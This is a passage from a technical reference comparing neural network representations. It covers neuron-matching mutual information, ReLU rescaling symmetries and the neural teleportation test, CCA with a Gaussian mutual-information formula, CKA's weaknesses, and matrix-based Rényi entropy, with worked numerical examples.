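3. Reordering the neurons only reorders the matrix's rows or columns. One-to-one matching considers every possible pairing, so the highest total also stays the same.

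The class therefore consists of permutations combined with a separate bijection for each neuron. It includes nonlinear changes that would alter CKA or Procrustes distance, but it excludes rotation, which mixes neurons but leaves both measures unchanged.

A layer with two neurons that output a and b shows the effect of a rotation. Turning it by 45 degrees gives

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2.

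The neuron u is 0 half the time and √2 or −√2 a quarter of the time each, so H(u) = 1.5 bits. Once a is known, u has two equally likely values, so H(u|a) = 1 bit and I(a;u) = 0.5 bits. The same calculation applies to the other pairs.

| Mutual information in bits | a | b | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each feature is now spread over both neurons. Every neuron's best score falls from 1 bit to 0.5, and the total for the best matching falls from 2 bits to 1. The two whole layers still share 2 bits, because a and b can be computed from u and v as a = (u + v)/√2 and b = (u − v)/√2.

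When features are discrete, a rotation can also leave the matching total unchanged. After a 30-degree rotation, each neuron takes four different values, which identify both a and b. Each original neuron then shares 1 bit with each rotated neuron, so the matching total is 2 bits, the same as without the rotation. Dividing each pair's mutual information by its joint entropy would show the difference, because matched pairs would score 0.5 instead of 1.

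The best correlation also drops in the 45-degree example, from 1 to 0.71. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) derive that a neuron mixing n uncorrelated features equally has a correlation of 1/√n with a neuron that carries only one of them. For three features, the correlation is 0.58, and if each feature is equally likely to be +1 or −1, the mutual information is 0.31 bits.

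Longon and colleagues also found such differences in trained networks. They trained pairs of small networks to compress 64 features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons, starting the two networks in each pair from different weights. They then compared how neurons in the two networks mixed the features that both represented. Almost every neuron's best correlation with a neuron in the other network was below 0.5. They also trained sparse autoencoders, networks that try to separate mixed features, on the activations. Matching the separated features instead of the neurons raised the score sharply for networks with 16 and 32 neurons. It lowered the score for networks with 8 neurons, possibly because they had few features in common.

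### Rescaling a neuron without changing the function

Rotations matter less if two trained networks that compute the same function cannot differ by a rotation. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) identifies which linear changes before an activation function can be undone by a linear change after it.

| Activation function | Changes that can be undone |
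|---|---|
| None | Any invertible linear map |
| ReLU | Reordering, and multiplying each neuron by its own positive factor |
| Sigmoid | Reordering |
| A power xᵈ, with d above 1 | Reordering, and multiplying each neuron by its own nonzero factor |

The ReLU row does not include rotation. The next layer's weights can reverse a rotation applied to the activations after the ReLU, but in general no choice of weights before the ReLU would produce the rotated activations, some of which can be negative.

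Godfrey and colleagues tested this on a small image network. They applied either a random rotation or a random reordering and rescaling just before one layer's ReLU, froze the network up to that layer and retrained the rest. The rotation lowered accuracy significantly more. They also joined the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another, allowing only reordering and positive rescaling in between. At most layers, this lowered accuracy by less than about 10%. An unrestricted linear map did better, so the neurons of separately trained networks are not simply reordered and rescaled copies of each other.

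The rescaling works because relu(τz) = τ·relu(z) for any positive τ. Take the network 3·relu(2x − 1) + 5·relu(4 − x) from the start of this reference. Multiplying the first neuron's incoming weight and bias by 2 and the second's by 1/2, and dividing their outgoing weights by the same factors, gives

1.5·relu(4x − 2) + 10·relu(2 − 0.5x).

At x = 2 the activations change from (3, 2) to (6, 1), but the output stays 19. *Neural Teleportation* (2020) applies this kind of change to whole networks and extends it to any activation function and any nonzero factor. This may require changing the activation function. For example, a negative factor turns ReLU into min(0, x), as *The Representation Theory of Neural Networks* (2020) explains.

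### The neural teleportation test

A teleported network computes exactly the same function as the original, so the correct result of comparing them is known. In September 2026, Armenta's *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* used such pairs to test similarity measures on three trained image classifiers (ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet).

For each architecture, Armenta drew 50 sets of factors uniformly at random between 0 and 2, and compared the penultimate layer before and after rescaling on 25,000 ImageNet images. These networks use batch normalisation, which shifts and scales activations by stored averages, so it does not satisfy the rule for ReLU. The software divides out the incoming factor before batch normalisation and applies the new factor afterwards, so the function stays exactly the same.

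Armenta ran nine measures. One failed to produce a usable value, and the table gives the averages for the other eight.

| Measure | Score for identical layers | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-121 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 1 | 0.908 | 0.902 | 0.935 |
| Angular CKA | 0 | 0.432 | 0.445 | 0.361 |
| Bures similarity | 1 | 0.920 | 0.925 | 0.956 |
| Distance correlation | 1 | 0.908 | 0.954 | 0.970 |
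| RSA, by ranks | 1 | 0.841 | 0.908 | 0.958 |
| Procrustes distance | 0 | 776.6 | 1471.4 | 632.1 |
| Soft-matching distance | 0 | 21.93 | 60.73 | 32.22 |
| Difference between outputs | 0 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

None of the eight measures showed exact invariance. The evidence comes from six of them, because angular CKA is the arccosine of CKA and the last row is a check that the networks' outputs agree. The Procrustes distances are 23% to 30% of the largest value possible for these activations.

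CKA is unaffected by a factor that is the same for all neurons, but here each neuron has its own. If two uncorrelated neurons have equal variance and we multiply one by 2 and the other by 1/2, CKA between the old and new layers is 0.75. In Armenta's test, however, rescaling lowered CKA only modestly. CKA was 0.90–0.94 between a network and its rescaled copy, compared with 0.36–0.54 between two different architectures and at most 0.06 between a trained network and an untrained one. A narrower range of factors around 1 would have changed the scores less.

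Dividing each neuron's activations by their standard deviation removes the error, because it cancels any positive factor. Every geometric measure in the table would then give its perfect score. Klabunde and colleagues mention normalised columns as a condition for making Procrustes distance invariant to the symmetries of ReLU. After this scaling, however, a neuron that barely varies counts as much as one that varies a lot, and the score is no longer invariant to rotation.

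Whether a measure should ignore these factors is debatable, even though they have no effect on what a network computes, because training may not set them as arbitrarily as Armenta's random draws did. Li and colleagues found that average activations vary considerably between neurons within a network, but that the distribution of these averages is almost identical across networks. The scale of a neuron may therefore be evidence of how training works. Kornblith and colleagues made a similar argument about the directions in which activations vary most.

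### How neuron-wise mutual information would score

Exact neuron-wise mutual information would pass the teleportation test. Multiplying a neuron by a nonzero factor is a bijection, so the neuron shares all H(Xᵢ) bits with its rescaled copy. No other neuron can share more with it, so pairing each neuron with its own copy gives the highest possible total. Dividing each pair's mutual information by its joint entropy gives 1, as long as the neuron is not constant. The correlation that Li and colleagues used would also give 1 for each pair, because it does not depend on the scale of either neuron.

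A measure can pass the test and still not be useful. If the 25,000 images are the whole population, any two neurons that each give every image a different activation have 14.6 bits of mutual information, the same as either neuron has with a rescaled copy of itself.

Fixed-width bins avoid this saturation but lose the invariance. Suppose a neuron's activations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the bins are 1/8 wide, starting at 0. The table compares the binned neuron with its rescaled copy.

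| Factor | Entropy of the copy, in bits | Mutual information, in bits | Information ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any factor below 1/8 puts all of the copy's activations into one bin. With factors drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, this would happen to one neuron in 16, or about 128 of the 2,048 neurons in ResNet-152's penultimate layer if all of them had this distribution.

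The 5% bins in *Convergent Learning* largely avoid the problem. Multiplying by a positive factor keeps the activations in the same order, so the bin boundaries move with them. The exception is the extra bin, which has a fixed boundary at 10⁻⁶, so the factor matters there only if it moves activations across that boundary. Apart from that bin, the estimate is invariant to reordering the neurons and applying any strictly increasing function to each. Bijections that scramble the order of a neuron's activations also leave exact mutual information unchanged, but they can change the binned estimate.

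## Mutual information under a Gaussian assumption

Matching single neurons misses information that a network spreads over several of them. Treating two whole layers as jointly Gaussian is one way to include this information while trying to avoid the saturation of exact mutual information. Under this assumption, every weighted sum of the two layers' activations follows a bell curve. The layers' mutual information then depends only on correlations, which an experimenter can calculate from the two tables of activations. However, the result reflects only linear relationships between the layers.

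### Canonical correlations

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Hotelling proposed in 1936, finds weighted sums of neurons on which two layers agree. Wells, Thurimella and Bacallado (2024), in *Regularised Canonical Correlation Analysis*, define it as a series of choices:

1. Choose a weighted sum of the first layer's neurons and a weighted sum of the second layer's neurons so that the correlation between the two sums is as high as possible. This is the first canonical correlation, ρ₁.
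2. Choose another such pair with the highest possible correlation, ρ₂, among sums that are uncorrelated with those already chosen from the same layer.
3. Continue until the narrower layer has no directions left.

In the earlier example of a layer rotated by 45 degrees, the best correlation between single neurons dropped from 1 to 0.71. CCA can undo the rotation with its weighted sums, so both canonical correlations are 1.

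In practice, one matrix calculation gives all the correlations at once. Let C_X and C_Y be the covariance matrices of the two layers, and let C_XY contain the covariances between them. The canonical correlations are the singular values of

C_X^(−1/2) · C_XY · C_Y^(−1/2).

### From correlations to bits

Wells and colleagues also prove the formula for mutual information, which takes three steps:

1. Replace the neurons of each layer with its canonical sums, scaled to have a variance of 1. This is an invertible change to each layer, so it leaves the mutual information the same.
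2. Each new variable correlates only with its partner in the other layer. Jointly Gaussian variables that are uncorrelated are also independent, so the mutual information of the layers is the sum over the pairs.
3. Within a pair, each variable has a differential entropy of ½ log₂(2πe), and the two together have ½ log₂[(2πe)²(1 − ρ²)]. Subtracting the joint entropy from the sum of the separate ones leaves −½ log₂(1 − ρ²).

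Therefore

I(X;Y) = −½ Σᵢ log₂(1 − ρᵢ²).

Two layers with canonical correlations of 0.9 and 0.5 share 1.20 + 0.21 = 1.41 bits. The number of bits rises slowly at first and then without limit:

| Correlation | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 1.20 | 2.83 | 4.48 | Infinite |

A correlation of 1 means that an exact linear equation connects the two layers, which is one way deterministic layers can have infinite mutual information.

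### Scores that average the correlations

Researchers who compare networks with CCA usually average the correlations instead of adding up bits. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) introduced this approach for deep networks in *SVCCA*. Their method reduces each layer to the directions in which its activations vary most, then averages the canonical correlations between the reduced layers. It keeps enough directions to explain 99% of the variance, because many of the remaining ones are mostly noise. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they found that keeping 25 directions in a layer gave nearly the same accuracy as using all 512 of its neurons. They also found that layers near the input generally settled into their final form first.

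Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the directions but gives more weight to those that account for more of one layer's activations. Suppose the canonical correlations are 0.9 and 0.5, and the first layer has two uncorrelated neurons, one for each correlation. If the first neuron's activations are ten times as large as the second's, PWCCA gives (10 × 0.9 + 0.5)/11 = 0.86. If the second neuron's activations are ten times as large as the first's, it gives 0.54. In both cases, the plain average of the correlations is 0.7 and the Gaussian mutual information is 1.41 bits.

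*Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, 2018) introduced PWCCA and used it to compare image networks that generalise to new examples with networks that memorise their training data. The networks that generalised were more similar to one another. This is the opposite of the prediction made for the five-bit experiment, that networks trained on random labels would be more alike. The result counts against the general idea, but it does not refute the prediction for small networks, because the tasks and the measure were different.

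The Gaussian formula and the averages can rank pairs of layers in opposite orders:

| Score | Correlations 0.99 and 0.3 | Correlations 0.8 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mutual information, in bits | 2.89 | 1.47 |
| Mean correlation | 0.645 | 0.800 |
| Mean squared correlation | 0.535 | 0.640 |

All three scores rank two pairs of layers the same way if their lists of correlations have the same length and every correlation in one list is at least as high as its counterpart in the other. The rankings can differ when one pair is almost perfectly correlated in a few directions and weakly correlated in the rest, because a near-perfect correlation raises mutual information far more than it raises an average. Width also matters, because adding an unrelated neuron to each layer adds a correlation of zero. In the earlier example, this lowers the mean correlation from 0.7 to 0.47 but leaves the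 mutual information at 1.41 bits.

When all the correlations are weak, the averages correspond to information-theoretic quantities. Mutual information in nats is then close to half the sum of the squared correlations. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) explains that the sum of the unsquared correlations approximates Wyner's common information, which is the least information that a third variable must carry about two others to make them independent once it is known. Neither approximation holds for strong correlations.

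Another classical summary, Wilks' lambda, is the product of all the factors 1 − ρᵢ². The Gaussian mutual information is −½ log₂ of this product, so the two give the same similarity ranking of layer pairs, with a lower lambda meaning higher similarity. Klabunde and colleagues list Wilks' lambda among the prominent summaries that nobody had used to compare representations.

None of these scores measures whether the part of a wide layer that has no counterpart in the other layer is useful. Raghu and colleagues give the example of a layer with 50 dimensions and two layers with 200, each of which contains the same 50. The canonical correlations are the same for both wide layers, even though the other 150 dimensions are noise in one and useful in the other. If the noise is small, the 99% cut removes it, and the number of remaining directions (50 or 200) distinguishes the two cases. The averaged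 score is still 1 for both, because it divides by the size of the smaller layer. Like mutual information divided by the smaller entropy, it measures whether one layer contains the other.

### Invariance to invertible linear maps

Let R be a layer's table of activations and A an invertible matrix. The weighted sum of RA's columns with weights u is RAu, which is also the weighted sum of R's columns with weights Au. Since A is invertible, every weighted sum of R's columns can be written this way. CCA therefore searches over the same sums when R is replaced with RA, and finds the same correlations. Any score that depends only on the correlations, including the Gaussian mutual information, is invariant to invertible linear maps of either layer.

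Multiplying each neuron by its own nonzero factor is one such map, so these scores would pass the teleportation test, which CKA failed. PWCCA lacks this invariance because its weights depend on the size of the activations. SVCCA has it only if the map doesn't change which directions the 99% cut keeps. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated neurons, a and b, with equal variance, and we compare it with a layer that outputs only b. SVCCA gives 1. If we multiply b by 0.001 in the first layer, the cut removes it and SVCCA gives 0, even though the next layer could undo the change by multiplying b by 1,000.

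### Layers with at least as many neurons as inputs

The theorem of Kornblith and colleagues on wide layers follows from this invariance. Let R and S be two tables with N inputs and D neurons, where D is at least N, and suppose that both have rank N, so that no row is a weighted sum of the others. If m is invariant to invertible linear maps, then m(R,T) = m(S,T) for every table T. The proof constructs a map that turns R into S:

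1. Add D − N independent rows to R, all perpendicular to the existing ones, to get an invertible square table R′. Do the same with S to get S′.
2. Let A = R′⁻¹S′. Then A is invertible, and R′A = S′.
3. The first N rows of this equation are RA = S.
4. By invariance, m(R,T) = m(RA,T) = m(S,T).

T could be a trained layer, R the corresponding layer in another trained network, and S a layer with random weights. The measure would give the same score when comparing T with R as when comparing T with S.

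Subtracting the column means lowers the highest possible rank by one, so N − 1 neurons are enough in practice. Here are two layers with two neurons each and three inputs:

| Input | Activations in R | Activations in S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (5, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−3, 0) |
| 3 | (−1, −1) | (−2, −1) |

Inputs 1 and 2 are the closest pair in R, while inputs 2 and 3 are the closest pair in S. But the matrix with rows (5, 1) and (−3, 0) turns R into S, so both canonical correlations are 1 and the Gaussian mutual information is infinite. CKA with inner products is 0.44.

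The Gaussian formula breaks down even sooner. Suppose two layers have 600 neurons each and we measure them on 1,000 inputs. The columns of each centred table span up to 600 of the 999 available dimensions. Two 600-dimensional spans must overlap in at least 201 dimensions, so at least 201 correlations are exactly 1.

With narrower layers the estimate is finite but still too high. If two layers of 100 neurons have independent Gaussian activations, their squared canonical correlations on 1,001 inputs add up to 10 on average. The Gaussian mutual information in nats is at least half this sum, by an inequality in *Database Alignment with Gaussian Features* (2019). The formula therefore gives at least 7.2 bits on average, although the true mutual information is zero.

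CKA avoids the theorem by giving up the invariance. If uᵢ and vⱼ are unit vectors along the principal directions of the two centred tables, and λᵢ and μⱼ measure how much the activations vary along them, then

mean squared canonical correlation = Σᵢⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / p,

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / √(Σᵢ λᵢ² · Σⱼ μⱼ²),

where p is the number of neurons in the narrower layer. CCA counts every direction equally, while CKA counts directions with more variance more heavily. A version of CCA with a penalty on large weights lies between the two, and after suitable normalisation it turns into CKA as the penalty grows. Kornblith and colleagues considered this version less useful for exploration because someone has to choose the penalty, and because the choice makes it less clear what "similarity" means.

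### Finding the corresponding layer

Kornblith and colleagues then tested the measures on trained networks. They trained ten convolutional networks with the same ten-layer architecture on CIFAR-10, each from different random weights. For each layer of one network, they used each measure to find the most similar layer in another, leaving out the final layer of class scores. They counted a match as correct if the two layers were in the same position. Random guessing among the nine remaining layers would be correct about 11% of the time.

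They ran a similar test on ten Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, trained to translate English into German. They recorded activations at four points within each of 12 sublayers, and the table gives the range over those points.

| Measure | Convolutional networks, % correct | Transformers, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 | 85.3–94.9 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 | 87.8–95.3 |
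| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 | 75.9–89.5 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 | 84.7–90.8 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 87.0–96.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9–83.7 |
| Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion | 22.2 | Not reported |
| CKA, inner products | 99.3 | 73.6–95.6 |
| CKA, Gaussian kernel, narrow | 80.6 | 70.5–76.5 |
| CKA, Gaussian kernel, medium | 99.1 | 89.1–98.1 |
| CKA, Gaussian kernel, wide | 99.3 | 80.8–95.8 |

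The result for convolutional networks supported using CKA, which became one of the most widely used measures. The test did not include the Gaussian formula, but the formula uses the same correlations as CCA, so it would probably have done no better.

The Transformer results suggest that layer width contributed heavily to CCA's failure on the convolutional networks, whose layers differ greatly in size. If each position in the image counts as a separate neuron, the first layer has 16,384 neurons, about a third of the number of training images, so even unrelated layers of that width would have a mean squared correlation of about 0.33. The Transformers' layers all had the same width, and the test used 75,804 tokens (words or parts of words), far more than the number of neurons in a layer. Here CCA worked well, and linear CKA had no consistent advantage.

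In the Transformers, CCA's linear invariance also hid a pattern that recurred across networks. Each sublayer has a step that multiplies every neuron by its own learned factor. After this step, CKA showed the pattern, which alternated between the two types of sublayer. CCA could not detect it because CCA gave identical similarities before and after the step.

### Weaknesses of CKA

A measure does well at layer matching if it is insensitive to the differences between training runs, but the test doesn't check whether the measure detects a loss of useful information. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt checked this in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), using the last layer of BERT, a language model. They deleted the layer's directions one by one, starting with those of least variance, until the distance from the original layer exceeded the usual distance between networks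 trained from different random weights. They also trained a linear classifier on the remaining directions to recognise whether a sentence expressed a positive or negative opinion. Its accuracy was 80% before any deletion, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Measure | Directions deleted before the change exceeded the threshold | Classifier accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
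| Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA, inner products | 97% | 63% |

CKA barely changed when the representation lost directions that the classifier needed, because it gives little weight to directions with low variance. PWCCA, by contrast, was too sensitive. When Ding and colleagues compared two BERT networks trained from different random weights, PWCCA gave a larger distance between the two networks' seventh layers than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network.

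The same weighting lets a high-variance direction dominate CKA even if it is irrelevant to the task. If one layer outputs a and another outputs a and an independent noise variable with three times the standard deviation, the canonical correlation is 1 because the second layer contains a perfect copy of the first, but CKA is 0.11. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives a general limit for strong noise spread over many neurons. If the original representation has k dimensions and there are P inputs, CKA falls to about √(k/P) or less, which is 0.1 for 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs.

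Copying a neuron has a similar effect. If one layer consists of two uncorrelated neurons a and b with equal variance, and another consists of ten copies of a and one of b, the CKA between the layers is 0.77. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows more generally that two networks can match exactly in their essential features and still have a low CKA because of duplicated, redundant or unequally scaled features.

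CKA can also be manipulated. According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), earlier work showed that moving the activations for a subset of the inputs can change the score considerably, and that an attacker can raise or lower the score without changing what the network does. The usual estimate of CKA also depends on how many inputs and neurons the experimenter samples.

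### What the Gaussian assumption misses

Suppose that a neuron in one network outputs x, which is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, and a neuron in another network outputs |x|, which a network can compute as relu(x) + relu(−x). The first output determines the second, and their mutual information is 1 bit. But each positive value of x has a negative counterpart with the same |x|, so the correlation is zero and the Gaussian formula gives 0 bits. The error can grow without limit. *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024), an astronomy paper, describes a case where the estimate from canonical correlations stays at zero while the true mutual information tends to infinity.

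The formula can also be wrong when the relationship is linear. The neurons a and a + b from the earlier example, where a and b are independent and uniform, share 0.72 bits. Their correlation is 0.71, so the formula gives 0.5 bits, which would be correct if a and b were Gaussian. In other cases the formula overestimates mutual information. Two neurons that are each +1 or −1 with equal probability and agree on 95% of inputs have a correlation of 0.9. The formula gives 1.20 bits, but the true value is 0.71 bits, and two such neurons cannot share more than 1 bit. Without further assumptions, the formula is neither a lower nor an upper bound on mutual information.

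The Gaussian formula also lacks the invariance to bijections that exact mutual information has. If x is Gaussian, the correlation between x and x³ is 0.77, so the formula gives only 0.66 bits for two neurons with activations x and x³, even though each determines the other. This can be an advantage when comparing networks, because a bijection that scrambles the activations lowers the score, as long as the layers are narrow compared with the number of inputs. But the formula measures how well linear maps can align two layers, and it gives the exact mutual information only if the layers are jointly Gaussian, as in a linear network with Gaussian inputs.

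Kernel CCA and deep CCA detect nonlinear relationships by applying nonlinear functions to each layer before correlating the results. The experimenter has to restrict these functions, because arbitrarily flexible ones can produce a correlation of 1 between any two layers that keep all inputs distinct. That would bring back the saturation that the Gaussian assumption was meant to avoid.

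## Entropy computed from kernel matrices

The Gaussian formula detects only linear relationships, and binning treats two activations as either the same or different. Kernel matrices avoid both restrictions by recording how similar a layer's activations are for each pair of inputs. Researchers can compute an entropy from these similarities without estimating the activations' probability distribution, so they can apply it to layers with thousands of neurons. They usually use matrix-based Rényi entropy, named after a family of entropies that includes Shannon's. It has a joint entropy, and its mutual information is defined as the sum of the two individual entropies minus the joint entropy, so the identity familiar from Shannon's theory holds by definition.

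### From similarities to bits

Wickstrøm, Løkse and colleagues (2019), in *Information Plane Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Matrix-Based Rényi's Entropy*, set out the definition, which they credit to Giraldo and colleagues. For a layer whose activations on N inputs are the rows r₁ to r_N, the calculation has four steps:

1. Fill an N-by-N matrix K with the similarity of every input to every other. Most researchers use the Gaussian kernel, Kᵢⱼ = exp(−‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical activations and approaches 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets the distance at which two inputs begin to count as different.
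2. Divide K by N to get a matrix A. Its diagonal entries are all 1/N, so its trace (their sum) is 1.
3. Find the eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_N of A. None is negative and they add up to 1, so they can take the place of probabilities.
4. Compute the entropy of order α:

S_α(A) = 1/(1 − α) · log₂ Σ λᵢ^α.

The formula is undefined at α = 1, but as α tends to 1 it approaches −Σ λᵢ log₂ λᵢ. This limit is Shannon's formula applied to the eigenvalues, and physicists call it von Neumann entropy.

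If the kernel takes only the values 0 and 1, each group of n inputs with identical activations forms a block of ones in K. After division by N, the block has a single nonzero eigenvalue, n/N, which is the group's probability. The entropy as α tends to 1 is therefore exactly the Shannon entropy of the grouping. A kernel value between 0 and 1 means that the layer only partly separates two inputs.

With two inputs and a kernel value of 0.5,

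A = ½ · [1, 0.5; 0.5, 1],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, and the entropy is 0.811 bits. A kernel value of 0 would give 1 bit, and a kernel value of 1 would give 0 bits.

For the joint entropy of two layers with kernel matrices K and L, multiply the matrices entry by entry, divide by N and take the entropy of the eigenvalues as before. Two inputs are similar in the product only if they are similar in both layers. If both layers use Gaussian kernels with the same bandwidth, multiplying the kernels adds the squared distances in the exponent, so the joint entropy is simply the entropy of one wide layer that contains the neurons of both. Mutual information is then

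I_α(A;B) = S_α(A) + S_α(B) − S_α(A,B).

### A layer compared with itself

In Shannon's theory, the joint entropy of a variable with itself is just its entropy, because a second copy adds nothing. Here the second copy squares every kernel value. In the two-input example 0.5 becomes 0.25, the eigenvalues become 0.625 and 0.375, and the joint entropy is 0.954 bits. The mutual information of the layer with itself is therefore

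0.811 + 0.811 − 0.954 = 0.668 bits,

and its information ratio with itself is 0.668/0.954 = 0.70 instead of 1.

Squaring a Gaussian kernel has the same effect as dividing its bandwidth by √2, so adding a second copy of the same activations is like measuring them with a narrower kernel. Only kernel values of 0 and 1 stay the same. Dividing I(A;B) by √(I(A;A) · I(B;B)), as Murphy and colleagues did for noisy encoders, would also work here, because it gives every layer a score of 1 against itself.

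A layer can score higher against another layer than against itself. Suppose a second layer doubles the first layer's activations and uses the same bandwidth. The distance between the two inputs doubles, so the kernel value falls from 0.5 to 0.5⁴ = 0.0625.

| | First layer with itself | First layer with its doubled copy |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the first layer | 0.811 | 0.811 |
| Entropy of its partner | 0.811 | 0.997 |
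| Joint entropy | 0.954 | 0.999 |
| Mutual information | 0.668 | 0.809 |
| Information ratio | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The doubled copy is a function of the first layer, yet it has a higher entropy, which is impossible with Shannon's entropy.

Some properties still hold. Yu, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks with Information Theory*, state that the joint entropy is at least as large as each separate entropy and no larger than their sum. Both bounds hold as the order tends to 1, so mutual information then lies between zero and the smaller of the two separate entropies.

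At order 2, the joint entropy can exceed its upper bound, the sum of the two layers' entropies. Take ten inputs and two layers with kernel values of 0 or 1. One layer separates the ninth input from the other nine, and the other layer separates the tenth. Each layer has an order-2 entropy of 0.286 bits, but their joint entropy is 0.599 bits, so the mutual information is −0.027 bits. Shannon's formula gives 0.016 bits for the same layers. *Gibbsian Entropy for General Wigner Distributions* (2026), a paper on quantum physics, likewise warns against defining Rényi mutual information as the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint entropy, because the result lacks some of the properties of mutual information.

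### What leaves the score unchanged

A Gaussian kernel depends only on the distances between the inputs' activation vectors. Rotating a layer, reordering its neurons or adding the same constant vector to every row preserves these distances, so it preserves K and every score computed from K. Multiplying the activations by a constant a has the same effect as dividing the bandwidth by a, so the score stays the same only if the bandwidth is scaled by the same factor as the activations.

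Other bijections usually change the distances. Multiplying each neuron by its own factor also changes them, so these scores would fail the neural teleportation test unless someone standardised the neurons first.

Kernels differ in which transformations leave them unchanged. *The Generalization Ridge* (2025), a study of language models, lists two alternatives to the Gaussian. The polynomial kernel, (u·v + c)ᵖ, uses inner products, so rotations do not affect it but shifts do. The Laplacian kernel sums the absolute differences between u and v over all neurons, so it is unaffected by shifts but changes under most rotations.

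Gong, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Computationally Efficient Approximations for Matrix-based Rényi's Entropy*, note that the entropy also stays the same if one rotates the kernel matrix, which mixes inputs rather than neurons. This invariance does not hold when comparing two layers, because rotating only one layer's kernel matrix changes the entrywise product of the two matrices and therefore the joint entropy.

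### The effect of the bandwidth

Let a and b each be +1 or −1, with all four combinations as inputs. Layer X outputs (a, 0.1b) and layer Y outputs (0.1a, b). Both layers keep the four inputs distinct, but X mainly separates them by a and Y mainly by b. The table shows the entropy of either layer and two information ratios as the order tends to 1.

| Bandwidth σ | Entropy in bits | Ratio of X with Y | Ratio of X with itself |
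|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 1.24 | 0.24 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

With a very small bandwidth, K approaches the identity matrix for any layer that keeps its inputs distinct. Gong and colleagues point out that this matrix has the highest possible entropy, log₂ N. Every pair of such layers then has a ratio of 1, the same saturation as with exact mutual information. With a very large bandwidth, every kernel value approaches 1, so the matrix has one eigenvalue near 1 and the rest near 0. All entropies and mutual information values approach zero, and even a layer's ratio with itself becomes small. The difference between X and Y is clear only at intermediate bandwidths.

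Wickstrøm and colleagues call the choice of bandwidth "always critical" and warn that rules of thumb often fail in high dimensions. Yu and colleagues used one such rule, Silverman's:

σ = h · n^(−1/(4+d)),

where n is the number of inputs, d the number of dimensions and h a factor chosen by experiment. For batches of 128 MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, the power of n is 0.99, so the rule returns almost exactly the factor h. They set h to 5 for activations and to 0.1 for the error signals that training sends backwards through the network. They then checked the rule that processing cannot add information, and it held in most cases. A few violations appeared among the error signals, which they thought might arise because the errors become tiny late in training and make Silverman's rule unreliable.

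Wickstrøm and colleagues tried dozens of bandwidths for each layer, from 0.1 to 10 times the average distance between inputs. They kept the one that made the layer's kernel matrix most similar to a matrix recording which inputs share a label. This makes sense for studying how a classifier groups its inputs, but it would be awkward for comparing two classifiers, because it tunes both kernel matrices to resemble the same label matrix before they are compared.

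*IBNorm* (2025) standardises the activations instead of adapting the bandwidth. It scales each input's activations to unit length and fixes the bandwidth at 1, the value that *The Generalization Ridge* also uses. The distance between two unit vectors is at most 2, so no kernel value can fall below exp(−2), or 0.14. If a layer represents 100 inputs by perpendicular unit vectors, every pair has a kernel value of 0.37. The layer's entropy is 5.10 bits out of a possible 6.64, and its information ratio with itself is 0.63. Scaling to unit length also removes the invariance to shifts, because a vector's length depends on where zero is.

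The order must also be chosen. Gong and colleagues recommend orders below 2, or even below 1, when rare values matter, and orders above 2 when typical behaviour matters. Most studies of networks use an order of 1.01 or the limit at order 1, which is Shannon's case. In the two-input example, an order of 1.01 gives an entropy of 0.810 bits, compared with 0.811 in Shannon's case. Order 2 gives 0.678 bits and lowers the layer's ratio with itself from 0.70 to 0.49.

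Computing time limits the number of inputs, N, because the time needed to calculate all the eigenvalues grows with the cube of N. Gong and colleagues developed approximations whose computing time grows more slowly than the square of N. Studies of trained networks have often used small batches instead. Wickstrøm and colleagues, for example, used 100 inputs, which limits the measured entropy to at most 6.64 bits.

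### Order 2 and CKA

At order 2 the eigenvalues are no longer needed. The sum of the squared eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix equals the sum of its squared entries, so

S₂(A) = −log₂ mean(Kᵢⱼ²),

where the mean runs over all N² pairs of inputs, including each input with itself. Substituting this into the identity gives

I₂(A;B) = log₂ { mean(Kᵢⱼ² Lᵢⱼ²) / [mean(Kᵢⱼ²) · mean(Lᵢⱼ²)] }.

CKA with the same kernels is

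CKA = Σ K̃ᵢⱼ L̃ᵢⱼ / √(Σ K̃ᵢⱼ² · Σ L̃ᵢⱼ²),

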